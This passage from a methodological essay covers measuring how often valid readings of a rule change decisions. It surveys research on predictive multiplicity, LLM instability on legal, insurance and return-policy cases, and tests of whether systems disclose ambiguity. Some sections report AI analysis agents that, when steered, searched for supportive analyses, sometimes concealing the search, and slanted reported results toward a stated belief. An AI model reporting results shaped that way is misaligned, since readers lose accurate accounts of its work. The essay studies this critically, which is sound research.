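The decision change rate is the share of cases in which moving from one valid reading to another changes the decision. It can be a share of all cases or of the ambiguous ones only:

rate over all cases = share of cases that are ambiguous × rate over ambiguous cases

Three invented collections of 1,000 cases show why a report needs both.

| Collection | Ambiguous | Decision changes | Rate, all cases | Rate, ambiguous cases |
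|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims at office A | 100 | 60 | 6% | 60% |
| Claims at office B | 300 | 60 | 6% | 20% |
| Test set built from office A's claims | 500 | 300 | 30% | 60% |

At both offices, the choice of reading changes the decision for 6% of claimants. But when a claim is ambiguous, the reading changes the decision 60% of the time at office A and only 20% of the time at office B, where staff might soon learn to ignore warnings about ambiguity. The test set's maker included many ambiguous cases to have enough to study, and that alone raised the overall rate to 30%, five times the rate at office A. The 60% rate among ambiguous cases still applies to office A, provided that the ambiguous cases in the test resemble those at the office.

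Both rates count a case in full even if only one officer in fifty would apply the reading that changes the decision. A weighted version takes account of how many people hold each reading. Let *q* be the total weight behind each decision. Two randomly drawn readers make the same decision with probability Σ*q*², so they decide differently with probability

1 − Σ*q*²

For the heating grant, the readings that lead to approval have a total weight of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the reading that leads to denial has a weight of 0.2. The chance that two officers reach different decisions is therefore 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32. The weights for each decision have to be added before squaring, because squaring the three weights separately gives 1 − 0.25 − 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.62, which is the chance that two officers choose different readings. In nearly half of those pairs, both officers would still approve the grant.

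With two possible decisions, this is the conflict probability that Dong and colleagues double to get DELTA. With three, the maximum rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The formula allows the same officer to be drawn twice, which noticeably changes the result for a small panel. Drawing two different officers from the ten gives 2 × 8 × 2 ÷ (10 × 9) = 0.36. To get a rate for a collection of cases, the test maker averages their results, again both with and without the settled cases, which score 0.

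The weights should come from people. Response sets show which readings belong on the list, and forced choices show how often each one would prevail. Without a panel, a test maker might give every reading equal weight. The heating grant would then score 0.44, but splitting the strictest reading into two near-identical versions would raise its score to 0.50. Panel weights avoid this problem because the officers who choose either version still make up 0.2 of the panel.

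### Equally accurate models that disagree

Statisticians studied a similar problem in models that predict outcomes such as rearrest or loan default. Several models can be almost equally accurate overall and still make different predictions for the same person. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this predictive multiplicity. They start from the most accurate model of a given type and treat every model whose error rate is at most, say, one percentage point higher as a competitor. They then define two measures:

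- "Ambiguity" is the share of people for whom at least one competing model reverses the original prediction.
- "Discrepancy" is the largest share of predictions that would change if a single competing model replaced the original.

Their "ambiguity" is the counterpart of the decision change rate, with competing models in place of readings. It concerns models, and doesn't imply that any person's case has two valid answers. Discrepancy corresponds to how many decisions would change at once if a council adopted one reading of "lives alone" for every claim.

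Marx and colleagues illustrate the difference with 100 people in four groups of 25. Four simple models are each wrong about exactly one group, and no model of that type does better.

| Group | True outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No | **Yes** |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | **Yes** | No | No | No |

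All four models are 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree about two groups, so discrepancy is 50%. But every group has a model that disagrees with the others, so ambiguity is 100%.

They then measured ambiguity and discrepancy on eight datasets about rearrest and failure to appear in court in the United States. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. On rearrest data from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that the news organisation ProPublica had investigated, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. This means the choice of model could reverse the prediction for 44% of people, although no single replacement model would reverse more than 17% of predictions. In the data on violent rearrest, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people, which is a good reason to report decision change rates by group as well.

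Two models' yes-or-no predictions for the same person can differ only if one of them is wrong. The share of people whose prediction changes between the models therefore cannot exceed the sum of the models' error rates, which is about 66% on the COMPAS data. Valid readings have no error rates, so there is no similar limit on how often they can conflict.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, define self-consistency as the chance that two randomly drawn models agree about a person, which is one minus the weighted rate. They trained 101 models on random resamples of the COMPAS data. Self-consistency was below 0.7 for about half of the people in the test data and close to 0.5 for nearly a quarter, whose predictions were essentially coin flips.

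The weighted and unweighted figures can be far apart. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 competing models from Catalan prison records and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. At least one model disagreed with the others for about 30% of these people, which is the unweighted rate. Two models drawn at random disagreed only 9% of the time, which is the weighted rate. Most of the disputed people were close to the threshold between the two predictions. Both figures are correct, but the predictions seem much more arbitrary to someone who hears only the 30%.

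### Decisions that come as numbers

Many models give a risk rather than a yes or no, and the risks from different models almost never match exactly. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, therefore add a threshold for how large a difference must be to count as a conflict. They also report, for each person, the lowest and highest risk that any competing model assigns. In one illustration, two models make the same yes-or-no predictions, but one puts an individual's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%.

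They applied the method to seven datasets from medicine, lending and criminal justice. The results for three of them, with a threshold of 20 percentage points and a tolerance of 1%, were:

| Dataset | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| COMPAS rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

For almost every apnea patient, some competing model moves the estimate by at least 20 points, but no single model does so for more than 1.2% of patients.

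Test makers also have to decide in advance how large a difference in doses or payments counts as a change, for example when two readings of a rule give grants of £200 and £210. Where a known cut-off determines the decision, it makes more sense to record whether the two numbers fall on different sides of it than to use a fixed minimum difference. If doctors treat only patients whose risk is above 50%, a move from 9% to 40% doesn't change the treatment, but a move from 49% to 51% does.

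### Why competing models are not competing readings

The measures used for models also work for readings, but the results have to be interpreted differently. When two models disagree about risk, later outcomes can show that at least one is wrong. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested an algorithm that uses these outcomes to correct models. It finds a group of people about whom two models disagree, compares each model's average prediction with what happened to the group, and corrects a model that was off. Suppose one model predicts an average rearrest risk of 30% for a group, another predicts 60%, and police rearrested 32% of the group. The algorithm would correct the second model. Repeating this step made the models almost identical on five datasets.

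Better models can also reduce disagreement. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of 1,500 models trained on medical tasks, found less predictive multiplicity when larger models were more accurate. Neither remedy would help the council, which would still have three defensible readings of "lives alone". A high rate of disagreement between models is therefore weak evidence of unresolved ambiguity, because the models may simply need improvement.

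### Ruling out other causes

When a language model works out the decisions, an answer can change because of a different reading, a different model, a reworded prompt, or chance, since most systems generate text partly at random. The test maker can separate these causes by changing one at a time.

| Cause to measure | What changes between runs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Only the random draw | Reading, model, prompt |
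| Wording | The phrasing of the prompt | Reading, model |
| Model | The model | Reading, prompt |
| Reading | The sentence that states the reading | Model, rest of the prompt |

Each comparison needs repeated runs because a model's decision can vary even under the same reading. Suppose a model approves the heating grant in 95% of runs when the prompt states the "most nights" reading, and in 5% when it states the "regularly" reading. One run under each reading will produce different decisions with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Two runs under the same reading will differ with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. The difference between these probabilities, 0.81, is due to the reading.

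Now suppose the approval rates are 60% and 40%. Two runs under different readings reach different decisions 52% of the time, and two runs under the same reading do so 48% of the time. A test maker who ran each reading once would record a changed decision in about half of such cases, and nearly all of those changes would be noise. For approval rates *a* and *b*, the gap is (*a* − *b*)².

The same mistake is common in studies of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that a study with one output per prompt attributes random variation to the prompts, and so can exaggerate how much wording matters. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits variation in test results into question difficulty, phrasing and run, and treats its figure for phrasing as an upper limit for a similar reason.

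*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) gives an idea of how many runs are needed. For each question, it ran each model with 10 random seeds and one wording, then with 30 wordings at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness. It then compared the average answers of different models. When refusals left fewer than two valid responses, the study recorded the model's random variation as undefined. Recording it as zero would have made a model that always refuses look perfectly consistent.

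Repeating one prompt many times is no substitute for varying it, because a phrasing that pushes a model towards denial will do so on every run. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, notes that agreement between runs supports conclusions only about the prompt and model tested.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) shows that a model's average accuracy can stay stable while its answers to individual questions change with the prompt's format. The paper applies Marx and colleagues' "ambiguity" to prompts, measuring the share of questions on which a model's answer depends on the format, such as the order of the multiple-choice options. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, the accuracy of an older open model, GPT-NeoX-20B, stayed close to 29% across formats. But its answer changed on 52% of the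 questions, with gains on some offsetting losses on others. Each model's answer was the option it assigned the highest probability, so random sampling did not cause these changes.

That study tested older models, so it provides little evidence about how current systems behave, but it does show a risk in test design. Each question had one correct answer, so a test maker who treated changed answers as a sign of ambiguity would have mislabelled half the set. Consistent answers don't prove that a case is settled either. On a question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline in every format, although that drug has known risks in pregnancy.

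The wording control works only if the new phrasing doesn't introduce a new reading. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all versions of a prompt to keep the same task or rubric, inserted material, answer format, reasoning level and scoring. Deciding whether two versions keep the same task still takes judgement. For example, "Is she the only resident?" favours the "main address" reading, even though it looks like a paraphrase of "Does she live alone?" The simplest safeguard is to state the reading in every version and have a judge confirm that all versions mean the same thing.

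Changing the model is the hardest control to interpret. Dong and colleagues cite Clifford and colleagues (2026), who found that different "executors" of the same written principles agreed only 73% of the time. If two models disagree about the heating grant after the prompt has stated the reading, one may have made a mistake, or the statement may still be too vague. Looking at the models' reasons, or asking an officer to apply the same statement, should show which.

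### Missing and surplus readings

All these rates depend on the list of readings. Leaving out a reading can lower the unweighted rate but never raise it, because an extra reading can't remove a conflict between the others. To measure how much an incomplete search can matter, Marx and colleagues repeated the COMPAS analysis with 1,100 models, made by varying two settings in a standard statistics package. They found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, when the true figures were 44% and 17%. A short search can therefore show that conflicts exist, but it can't rule them out.

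Their full search started from the opposite prediction for each person. They looked for the most accurate model that gave that prediction, then checked whether it was accurate enough to count as a competitor. The same idea works for readings. The test maker takes the decision that nobody has proposed, looks for the best argument for it, and asks the panel whether that argument is defensible. This is more likely to turn up a missing reading than asking people for more interpretations.

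Leaving out a reading can make the weighted rate too low or too high. Without the strictest reading of "lives alone", the rate falls from 0.32 to 0. Leaving out the "most nights" reading instead, and rescaling the weights of the other two, raises it to 0.41, because that reading also supported approval.

Listing too many readings causes the opposite problem. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) discusses this problem in multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable version of a data analysis to see how much the result varies. If a researcher treats five two-way choices as arbitrary when each has a clearly better option, only one of the 32 resulting versions (3%) is justified. With five three-way choices, the share falls to 0.4%.

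Del Giudice and Gangestad give an example from a real study of teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. The study measured well-being with many different combinations of questions from longer questionnaires. One full questionnaire has 25 questions and a reliability of about 0.80, where 1 means no random error. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that a single question has a reliability of about 0.14. The analysis included more than 15,000 of these shortened measures, and most of them were poor, although such a large number makes the analysis look thorough.

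A single bad reading can inflate the decision change rate by making the decision appear to change in a settled case. Panel weights limit this error in the weighted rate because a reading that no judge would apply has a weight of zero.

Del Giudice and Gangestad sort choices into those where the options are equivalent, those where one option is better, and those where nobody knows whether one is better. Test makers can sort doubtful readings similarly, keeping those the panel accepts, dropping those it rejects, and reporting the rate with and without those on which it is divided. If the rate is 12% without the disputed readings and 40% with them, reporting a single number would be misleading.

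Software can help find candidates. Ye and colleagues' system also checks whether options are distinct and whether a plausible one is missing. These checks matched experts' verdicts on 91% of written test cases, but Ye and colleagues describe the checks as noisy. A model asked to find missing options will also tend to find some, so the panel should review its suggestions before they are added to the list.

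## How often decisions change in law, customer policy and data analysis

In the main experiments in these fields, researchers give the same case to a model many times, or to several models, and count how often the answer changes, without starting from a list of readings. This count is a decision change rate only if the answers come from different valid readings, because chance, wording and the choice of model can also change the answer.

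### Appeals that divided the judges

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) took hard questions from 500 cases that US federal appeals courts had decided by two judges to one, each with a majority opinion and a dissent. It excluded very short decisions, which tend to be about procedure, and disputes under state law, which varies by state. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side, with the names changed and no hint of who had won. Each summary was followed by the question of which party should prevail.

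Three models from 2024 answered every question 20 times. The researchers kept everything they controlled the same between calls, including the text and the temperature, which was 0. They measured a model's stability on a question as the share of its 20 answers that went to the party it chose more often, so a 14 to 6 split gives a stability of 70%. They called a model unstable on a question if its stability was below 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The researchers also tested o1, which runs only at temperature 1, on 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 14 of them.

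These rates are unweighted, so a question counts as unstable even if only one of its 20 answers differs from the rest. Two randomly chosen answers to a question differ at most half the time, so weighting each question by how often its answers differ would lower the rates to at most about 22% for GPT-4o and 25% for Gemini. The weighted rates are below these limits because both models had many questions with stability just under 100%.

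The changes here are due to chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme can't see inside the commercial systems, but they suggest that different servers may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. Still, both of the conflicting answers seem to be valid. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only different weight given to the same arguments.

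In one case, Colorado had stopped releasing names from criminal records to people who wanted to advertise to those named. Two lawyers and the director of a treatment programme claimed that this violated their right to free speech. The outcome depended partly on whether the restriction went further than the state's interest required. The models found that it met this standard when they upheld it, and that it didn't when they ruled the other way. GPT-4o's stability on the question was 60%, Claude's 55% and Gemini's 50%. This is good evidence that valid readings conflict, although only one expert read the pairs and the paper doesn't report how many.

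Questions that a model answers the same way every time may matter more for disclosure than unstable ones. All 500 questions had divided a panel of judges, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same party 20 times out of 20 on 447 of them. A lawyer who repeated one of those 447 as a check would have thought it was settled. Some may really have been settled, since a dissenting judge can be wrong and a summary can favour one side. Slanted summaries could also explain why the models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time but with the court only 46% to 54%. Which questions were unstable depended mostly on the model. Only 24 were unstable for all three, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

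The experiment doesn't show whether any single answer would have warned its user that the case was close. The first reply was often a long legal analysis, which could have included that warning, but a second prompt then asked for the name of one party, and only that name counted. A newer test has the same limitation. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model almost the same question after showing it arguments that an "advocate model" has written for each party. The last line of the reply must contain only a party's name.

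In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), AI agents passed 20.4% of the questions that required them to reconcile multiple or conflicting legal authorities, and 29.9% of the others. Every model did worse on the reconciliation questions, and the gap remained after allowing for the length of the marking scheme and the number of sources. Questions about whether a rule was valid at a given time were about as hard as the average, with 28.7% passed, so reconciling authorities seems to be a separate difficulty from spotting outdated law. The low pass rate doesn't measure ambiguity, however, because a question with conflicting authorities can still have one right answer, for example when a higher court has overruled a lower one.

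*Know Your Limits* (2026) suggests how silent commitments might arise. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a legal text, contradicts it, or is left open. Human annotators disagreed mostly about whether a statement followed or was left open. The models' most common error was to add an assumption and conclude that an open statement followed. Formal logic software tended instead to leave the statement open when a condition was missing. A user who sees only the model's conclusion can't tell that it depends on an added assumption.

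### Nine ways to ask about the same insurance policy

One argument for using language models to interpret legal texts, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues note, is that models would be more consistent than judges. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this on 138 short disputes based on real insurance contracts. In one of them, Belinda's home insurance covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source", such as a burst pipe. She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls.

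Each of 15 models judged every dispute under nine wordings of the question, with the facts and policy unchanged. The simplest was a yes-or-no question about whether the policyholder was covered. Others reversed the order of the options, labelled them A and B, or had the model say whether it disagreed with the statement that the policyholder was not covered. Models gave the same judgement under all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

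The more convoluted wordings account for much of that result. Four of the nine produced 67% of the minority answers, and without those four the answers were unanimous for 33% of items. GPT-4, the model that best matched human judgements, changed its answer at least once on 133 of the 138 disputes (96%), but on 125 of them it gave the same judgement under at least seven wordings. Purushothama and colleagues' counts imply that, about 31% of the time, GPT-4 would give opposite judgements under two different wordings chosen at random.

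Most of these changes are instability, and some are plain errors. Some models answered negated questions in the opposite way to humans, as though they had overlooked the "not", which would be a misreading of the question rather than a second reading of the policy. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes in the simplest wording. The models were also weak by current standards. Apart from GPT-4, they were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and several lacked the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

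The human answers are more useful for finding ambiguity. An earlier study put the same disputes to more than 1,300 native English speakers in the US and collected about 30 answers per dispute. Only 17% of respondents thought Belinda was covered, while GPT-4 strongly favoured cover. Answers like these show how opinion divides on each dispute, so a test maker could use them to pick the contested ones. Respondents could also answer "can't decide", but the models had to say yes or no, or choose an option. The researchers worked from the probabilities of the first word, so the models had no chance to report ambiguity.

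### Return requests under a vague policy

Amazon's return policy requires most products to be in "original or unused condition" but doesn't define the phrase. Another clause lists tags, hygiene seals and the manufacturer's packaging, but it is unclear whether a missing item rules out the return or only reduces the refund. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) built 40 return requests around clauses like these and combined each with 10 customer personas, for 400 scenarios. Each of four models played the service agent, and GPT-4o mini played the customer. A conversation could end in a full refund, a partial refund, a gift card, a denial, a replacement, escalation to a human agent, or the customer giving up.

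All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the scenarios, and each reached a different outcome in 13.3%. Borkakoty and colleagues also ran each model three times on 98 of the scenarios to measure how consistent each model's outcomes were.

| Runs compared | Same outcome |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with itself | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B with itself | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 with itself | 34.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B with itself | 28.6% |
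| GPT-4.1 with Qwen3.6-35B | 41.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 | 21.1% |

Four models will all agree less often than two runs do, even if every pair is equally likely to match, so the 4.2% shouldn't be compared directly with these figures. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-5 agreed with GPT-4.1 21% of the time and with itself only 34% of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between models would therefore occur even between runs of the same model.

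There is direct evidence that the requests have several valid answers, although it covers only 10 of the 40. Three annotators, who saw each request and the policy but no model's answer, gave response sets by ticking every outcome that an agent might plausibly choose. Each of the ten had between three and five plausible outcomes, and the annotators disagreed about at least one outcome for nine of them. Escalation is plausible for almost any difficult request, which raises the count slightly.

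The size of the disagreement is less reliable. Borkakoty and colleagues ran each of 60 candidate requests three times, then kept the 35 whose answers differed and only five whose answers stayed the same. The agreement rates therefore come mostly from requests chosen for being unstable, and are a poor guide to how often decisions on ordinary returns would change. Some decisions may also have differed because the agent learned different facts in different runs. The simulated customer gave some details only when the agent asked, and its replies were partly random.

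The number of outcome labels also affects how often decisions change. In a smaller airline version, based on Ryanair's policies, GPT-5 changed its outcome between runs in 46 of 100 scenarios. After the researchers merged labels that meant nearly the same thing, the number fell to 23.

The researchers reran 80 scenarios with added rules that resolved the ambiguities. If the ambiguous clauses caused the disagreement, the models should have agreed more often in the reruns. The published results don't include agreement, so they don't show how much of the disagreement came from those clauses. They include only quality scores from a judge model, in which adherence to the policy rose by 0.26 points on a five-point scale.

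Instructions about the agent's personality clearly affected how many requests it denied. Agents told to be "direct" and apply the policy strictly denied the most requests with every model. Those told to be "very helpful", with permission to bend small rules, denied the fewest. The retailer's instructions therefore partly determine how the agent reads the policy, and the customer can't see them. The customer's personality mattered much less. Neurotic and extraverted customers did slightly better and agreeable ones slightly worse, but no correlation was above about 0.11.

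Agents escalated 16% of the cases. Escalation is the closest of the seven outcomes to flagging ambiguity, but a customer who hears only that a colleague will take over doesn't learn that the policy has two readings. An agent that explained both readings and then granted the refund would be recorded as giving an ordinary refund. In a sample decision from the paper, the agent accepts the return of some make-up cloths but refuses a mirror and a foundation because they fail the "original-condition policy". The agent doesn't mention that the policy never defines that condition. Human annotators judged whether the agent had used discretion because the policy was unclear, under an item headed "Ambiguity Flagged". Borkakoty and colleagues report no results for this item, and an agent can use discretion without telling the customer.

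### Many analyses of one dataset

Data analysts also have to interpret their instructions. To find out whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin, they must decide which players to include, which other factors to adjust for and how to measure uncertainty. In a 2018 experiment, 29 teams of researchers answered that question with the same data. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

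Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with AI agents. They used the red-card data, a trial of AI coding tools, and US election surveys that record how much television news people watch. Four models each worked under five sets of instructions. Agents given the same dataset had to estimate the same quantity and say whether the hypothesis was "supported" or "not supported". An AI auditor read the full record of each run and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 analyses, or 67%.

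The analyses that passed still disagreed. In the television data, some found a positive effect and others a negative one. The agents adjusted for different numbers of factors, pooled the survey years differently, and used different regression methods and standard errors. In a separate test, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team in the red-card experiment. The new estimates clustered around that team's original result, so specifying the method removed most of the spread. A decision change rate needs a similar control, in which agents are told which reading to use, but this test covered only one team's method.

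Agents' verdicts changed modestly when they were told that the hypothesis was probably false, or that it was true, and changed more when they were told to search for the analysis that best supported it. There were two versions of the search instruction, and the stronger one also told agents not to mention the search in their report. The share of "supported" verdicts was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the stronger version than when agents were told the hypothesis was probably false, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected more than half of the analyses from the two search versions and about a fifth of the others, which reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

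Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief can be enough to change what an AI agent reports. They asked whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, 20 agents received a short statement of one belief and 20 received the opposing one. All were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 10 statistical models in each of 10 rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

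On immigration, estimates from agents with opposing beliefs differed by 0.020 on average, which is 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views who had analysed the same surveys. The gap between the agents was almost zero in the first round, grew as they explored, and widened again when they chose what to report. In one example, two agents saw nearly the same small negative estimate and responded in different ways that a statistician could defend. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and changed the model.

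The amount of searching probably explains why beliefs mattered more here than in Bertran and colleagues' experiment. Miao and colleagues required every agent to try 100 models, which gave a belief many chances to influence the result. Freedom to choose what to estimate doesn't seem to explain the difference, because similar gaps appeared when the researchers fixed that quantity in advance.

An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86%). Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics checked 40 of them, with three reviewers per analysis, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The reviewers had to say whether an analysis contained an error so serious that nobody should trust its estimate, which is close to asking whether the analysis is defensible. They often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the pass rate would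 probably change with a different panel.

A defensible method can still give a wrong answer. Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. Agents with opposing beliefs still reported different effects, with a gap of 0.008, so at least some of them had picked out chance patterns. Chance patterns may also explain part of the gap in the real data. Data analysis differs from the trampoline case because immigration either does or doesn't reduce support for welfare, and better data could eventually show which.

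### Finding the choice responsible

To map the possible analyses, Miao and colleagues added agents with no stated belief and collected every model that any agent had fitted to the immigration data. After review, 4,392 models remained, and 71% of them had a negative estimate. Two estimates drawn at random would have opposite signs about 41% of the time (2 × 0.71 × 0.29). Many of the estimates are close to zero, so a change of sign wouldn't always change a decision.

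The measure of immigration had the most influence on whether the effect was positive or negative, though no single choice fully determined this. Analyses that counted the immigrants living in a country usually found a negative effect, while those that counted new arrivals more often found a positive one. Both are readings of the word "immigration". Each group of agents tended to choose the measure that suited its belief.

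The map also shows how unusual a reported result is. For a result *t*, Miao and colleagues define the *m*-value as

*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with results ≤ *t*) and (share with results ≥ *t*)

One human team reported a strongly significant negative effect. Its *m*-value was 0.03, meaning that only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses found an effect at least as negative. If human analyses were typical of the agents' collection, 5% of the human analyses would have an *m*-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The comparison makes the big assumption that the agents' analyses are a fair sample of the defensible ones, but it is cheap to run, at about $100 for the whole immigration question.

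Miao and colleagues sorted choices into seven preset categories, but a fixed list can miss some choices. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, built their list from the code instead. They used 204 of Bertran and colleagues' red-card analyses, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 19 by human teams. Language models extracted each decision from the code and grouped the alternatives into "forks", and people could review doubtful cases. This produced 317 forks, most of them rare.

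Balaji and colleagues measured how evenly analysts divided at each fork by calculating the effective number of options, 1/Σ*q*², where *q* is the share of analyses taking each option. An 80/20 split gives 1.47 and an even two-way split gives 2. They call a fork pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reach it and its effective number of options is above 1.5. Only 17 forks met both conditions.

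They then estimated how much each fork contributed to the verdict in the agents' analyses. The method for calculating standard errors contributed the most, nearly three times as much as the next fork. Standard errors measure the uncertainty around an estimate, so changing the method can change whether an effect counts as significant without changing the effect's size. Consistent with this, the forks predicted the verdicts moderately well but hardly predicted the size of the effect. If an analyst wanted to warn readers about one choice in this dataset, the standard error method would be a good one to pick.

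This is still a correlation, because the agents chose their own combinations of options instead of being randomly assigned them. A proper test would change only the standard errors in each analysis and count how many verdicts flipped. The list of forks also isn't fully stable. Repeating the grouping step on the same input gave about 281 to 317 forks, though two complete runs agreed on all the common ones.

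Readers can't learn about a choice from a report that leaves it out. Balaji and colleagues could recover about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code from the written reports alone, and 53% of those in the human teams' code. In a direct comparison of code and text, 7% to 9% of decisions were never stated, but that figure roughly doubled when a different model made the comparison.

Bertran and colleagues' standard instructions required agents to document every methodological choice and discuss limitations, but a report could do this without flagging ambiguity. For example, it could name its method for standard errors without saying that another accepted method would reverse the verdict. Readers would be most likely to learn of a reversal from robustness checks, which repeat an analysis with different choices. The auditor scored these checks, but Bertran and colleagues don't say how often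 they revealed a reversal. In Miao and colleagues' study, the summaries given to reviewers described only the chosen analysis, so the reviewers couldn't know whether the other 99 analyses reached the same conclusion.

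## Designing a test of what the system tells the user

The experiments on law, returns and data analysis mostly recorded only final decisions. A test of disclosure has to collect the whole reply and code what the system tells the user.

### What counts as a flag

Suppose the pensioner from the heating grant example, whose son sleeps at her home three nights a week, asks a chatbot whether she can get the grant. The test maker needs codes for at least six kinds of reply:

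| Response | Example | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| One answer only | "Yes, you qualify." | None |
| Answer with its assumption stated | "Yes, assuming the council goes by your son's main address." | Partial |
| Several answers with the reason they differ | "Yes if 'live alone' means that nobody else has your home as a main address. No if it means that nobody else regularly sleeps there." | Full |
| Clarifying question | "Has the council told you how it defines 'live alone'?" | Partial |
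| Deferral to a person | "Please ask the council's benefits team." | None |
| General hedging | "Eligibility can depend on your circumstances." | None |

To flag the ambiguity fully, the system has to name the competing answers and the source of the conflict, which here is the meaning of "live alone". It can still recommend one answer. A stated assumption is only a partial flag, because the pensioner learns which reading the answer depends on but not that another reading would mean a refusal. Deferral and general hedging don't count, because both would also fit a settled case. Deferral becomes a flag if the system gives the reason, for example that the rules don't specify whether a regular overnight guest matters.

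*Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a tool whose output comes close to a full flag. Before writing any analysis code, the tool quotes the ambiguous phrase, explains how it could affect the analysis, asks a question and offers two readings. If one reading is conventional, the tool recommends it.

Clarifying questions are harder to code. "Could you tell me more?" leaves the pensioner to guess what matters. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark about gaps in research plans, has a useful grading rule. The grader imagines a cooperative person who answers only what the question explicitly asks, then checks whether that answer would fill the gap. A generic request for details fails this test. To count as disclosure, the question should also make clear that the answer could change the decision.

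When the ambiguity is unresolved, the user often can't answer the system's question. The pensioner doesn't know how the council reads its own rule. The test should therefore include a scripted reply, such as "I've told you everything I know", and code the system's next message too. Otherwise a system could earn credit for its question and then give one answer without mentioning the ambiguity. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) similarly controls its simulated user, who reveals only preferences from a fixed list and answers irrelevant questions with "Please proceed with your best judgment".

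Many replies combine several of these responses, so it is best to record separately whether each reply includes an answer, a stated assumption, a competing answer, an explanation of why the answers differ, a question, and so on. Only text addressed to the user should count. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent's explicit requests to the user for information or permission, but not the agent's checks of its own work.

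The coder shouldn't count a good outcome as a flag either. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Claude Opus took an instruction to "finalize" something to mean saving it rather than sending it. That was the safer reading, but the agent never mentioned the other one. *AgentAbstain* calls this "safety-by-luck", and a disclosure test should code it as a silent commitment. The coder also needs the reference label, because a reply that presents a valid answer alongside one the panel rejected isn't a full flag.

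### A settled partner for every ambiguous case

If a test contained only ambiguous cases, a system could score perfectly by attaching a warning to every reply. Each ambiguous case should therefore be paired with an unambiguous one. The system passes a pair only if it flags the ambiguous case and answers the other without a flag. A system that always flags ambiguity, or never does, fails every pair. A system that flags half of the cases at random would pass about a quarter of the pairs.

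Ellinger and Groh (2025) built a simple version of this test in *It Depends*. A short conversation mentions a helicopter and a drum, and the user asks, "Why can it fly?" Drums can't fly, so the question is settled. If the conversation also mentions an owl, "it" could mean the helicopter or the owl. All five models they tested handled at least 90% of the settled questions correctly, so only the ambiguous ones showed a large difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. On those, GPT-4o responded appropriately 81% of the time in English, while GPT-4o mini stayed below 13%.

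A test with only ambiguous cases can be misleading. *CLEAT* (2026) compares several ways of getting an agent to ask about vague instructions. Agents using some of these methods asked at similar rates when instructions were vague, but their accuracy differed substantially once the test also included complete instructions, which need no question.

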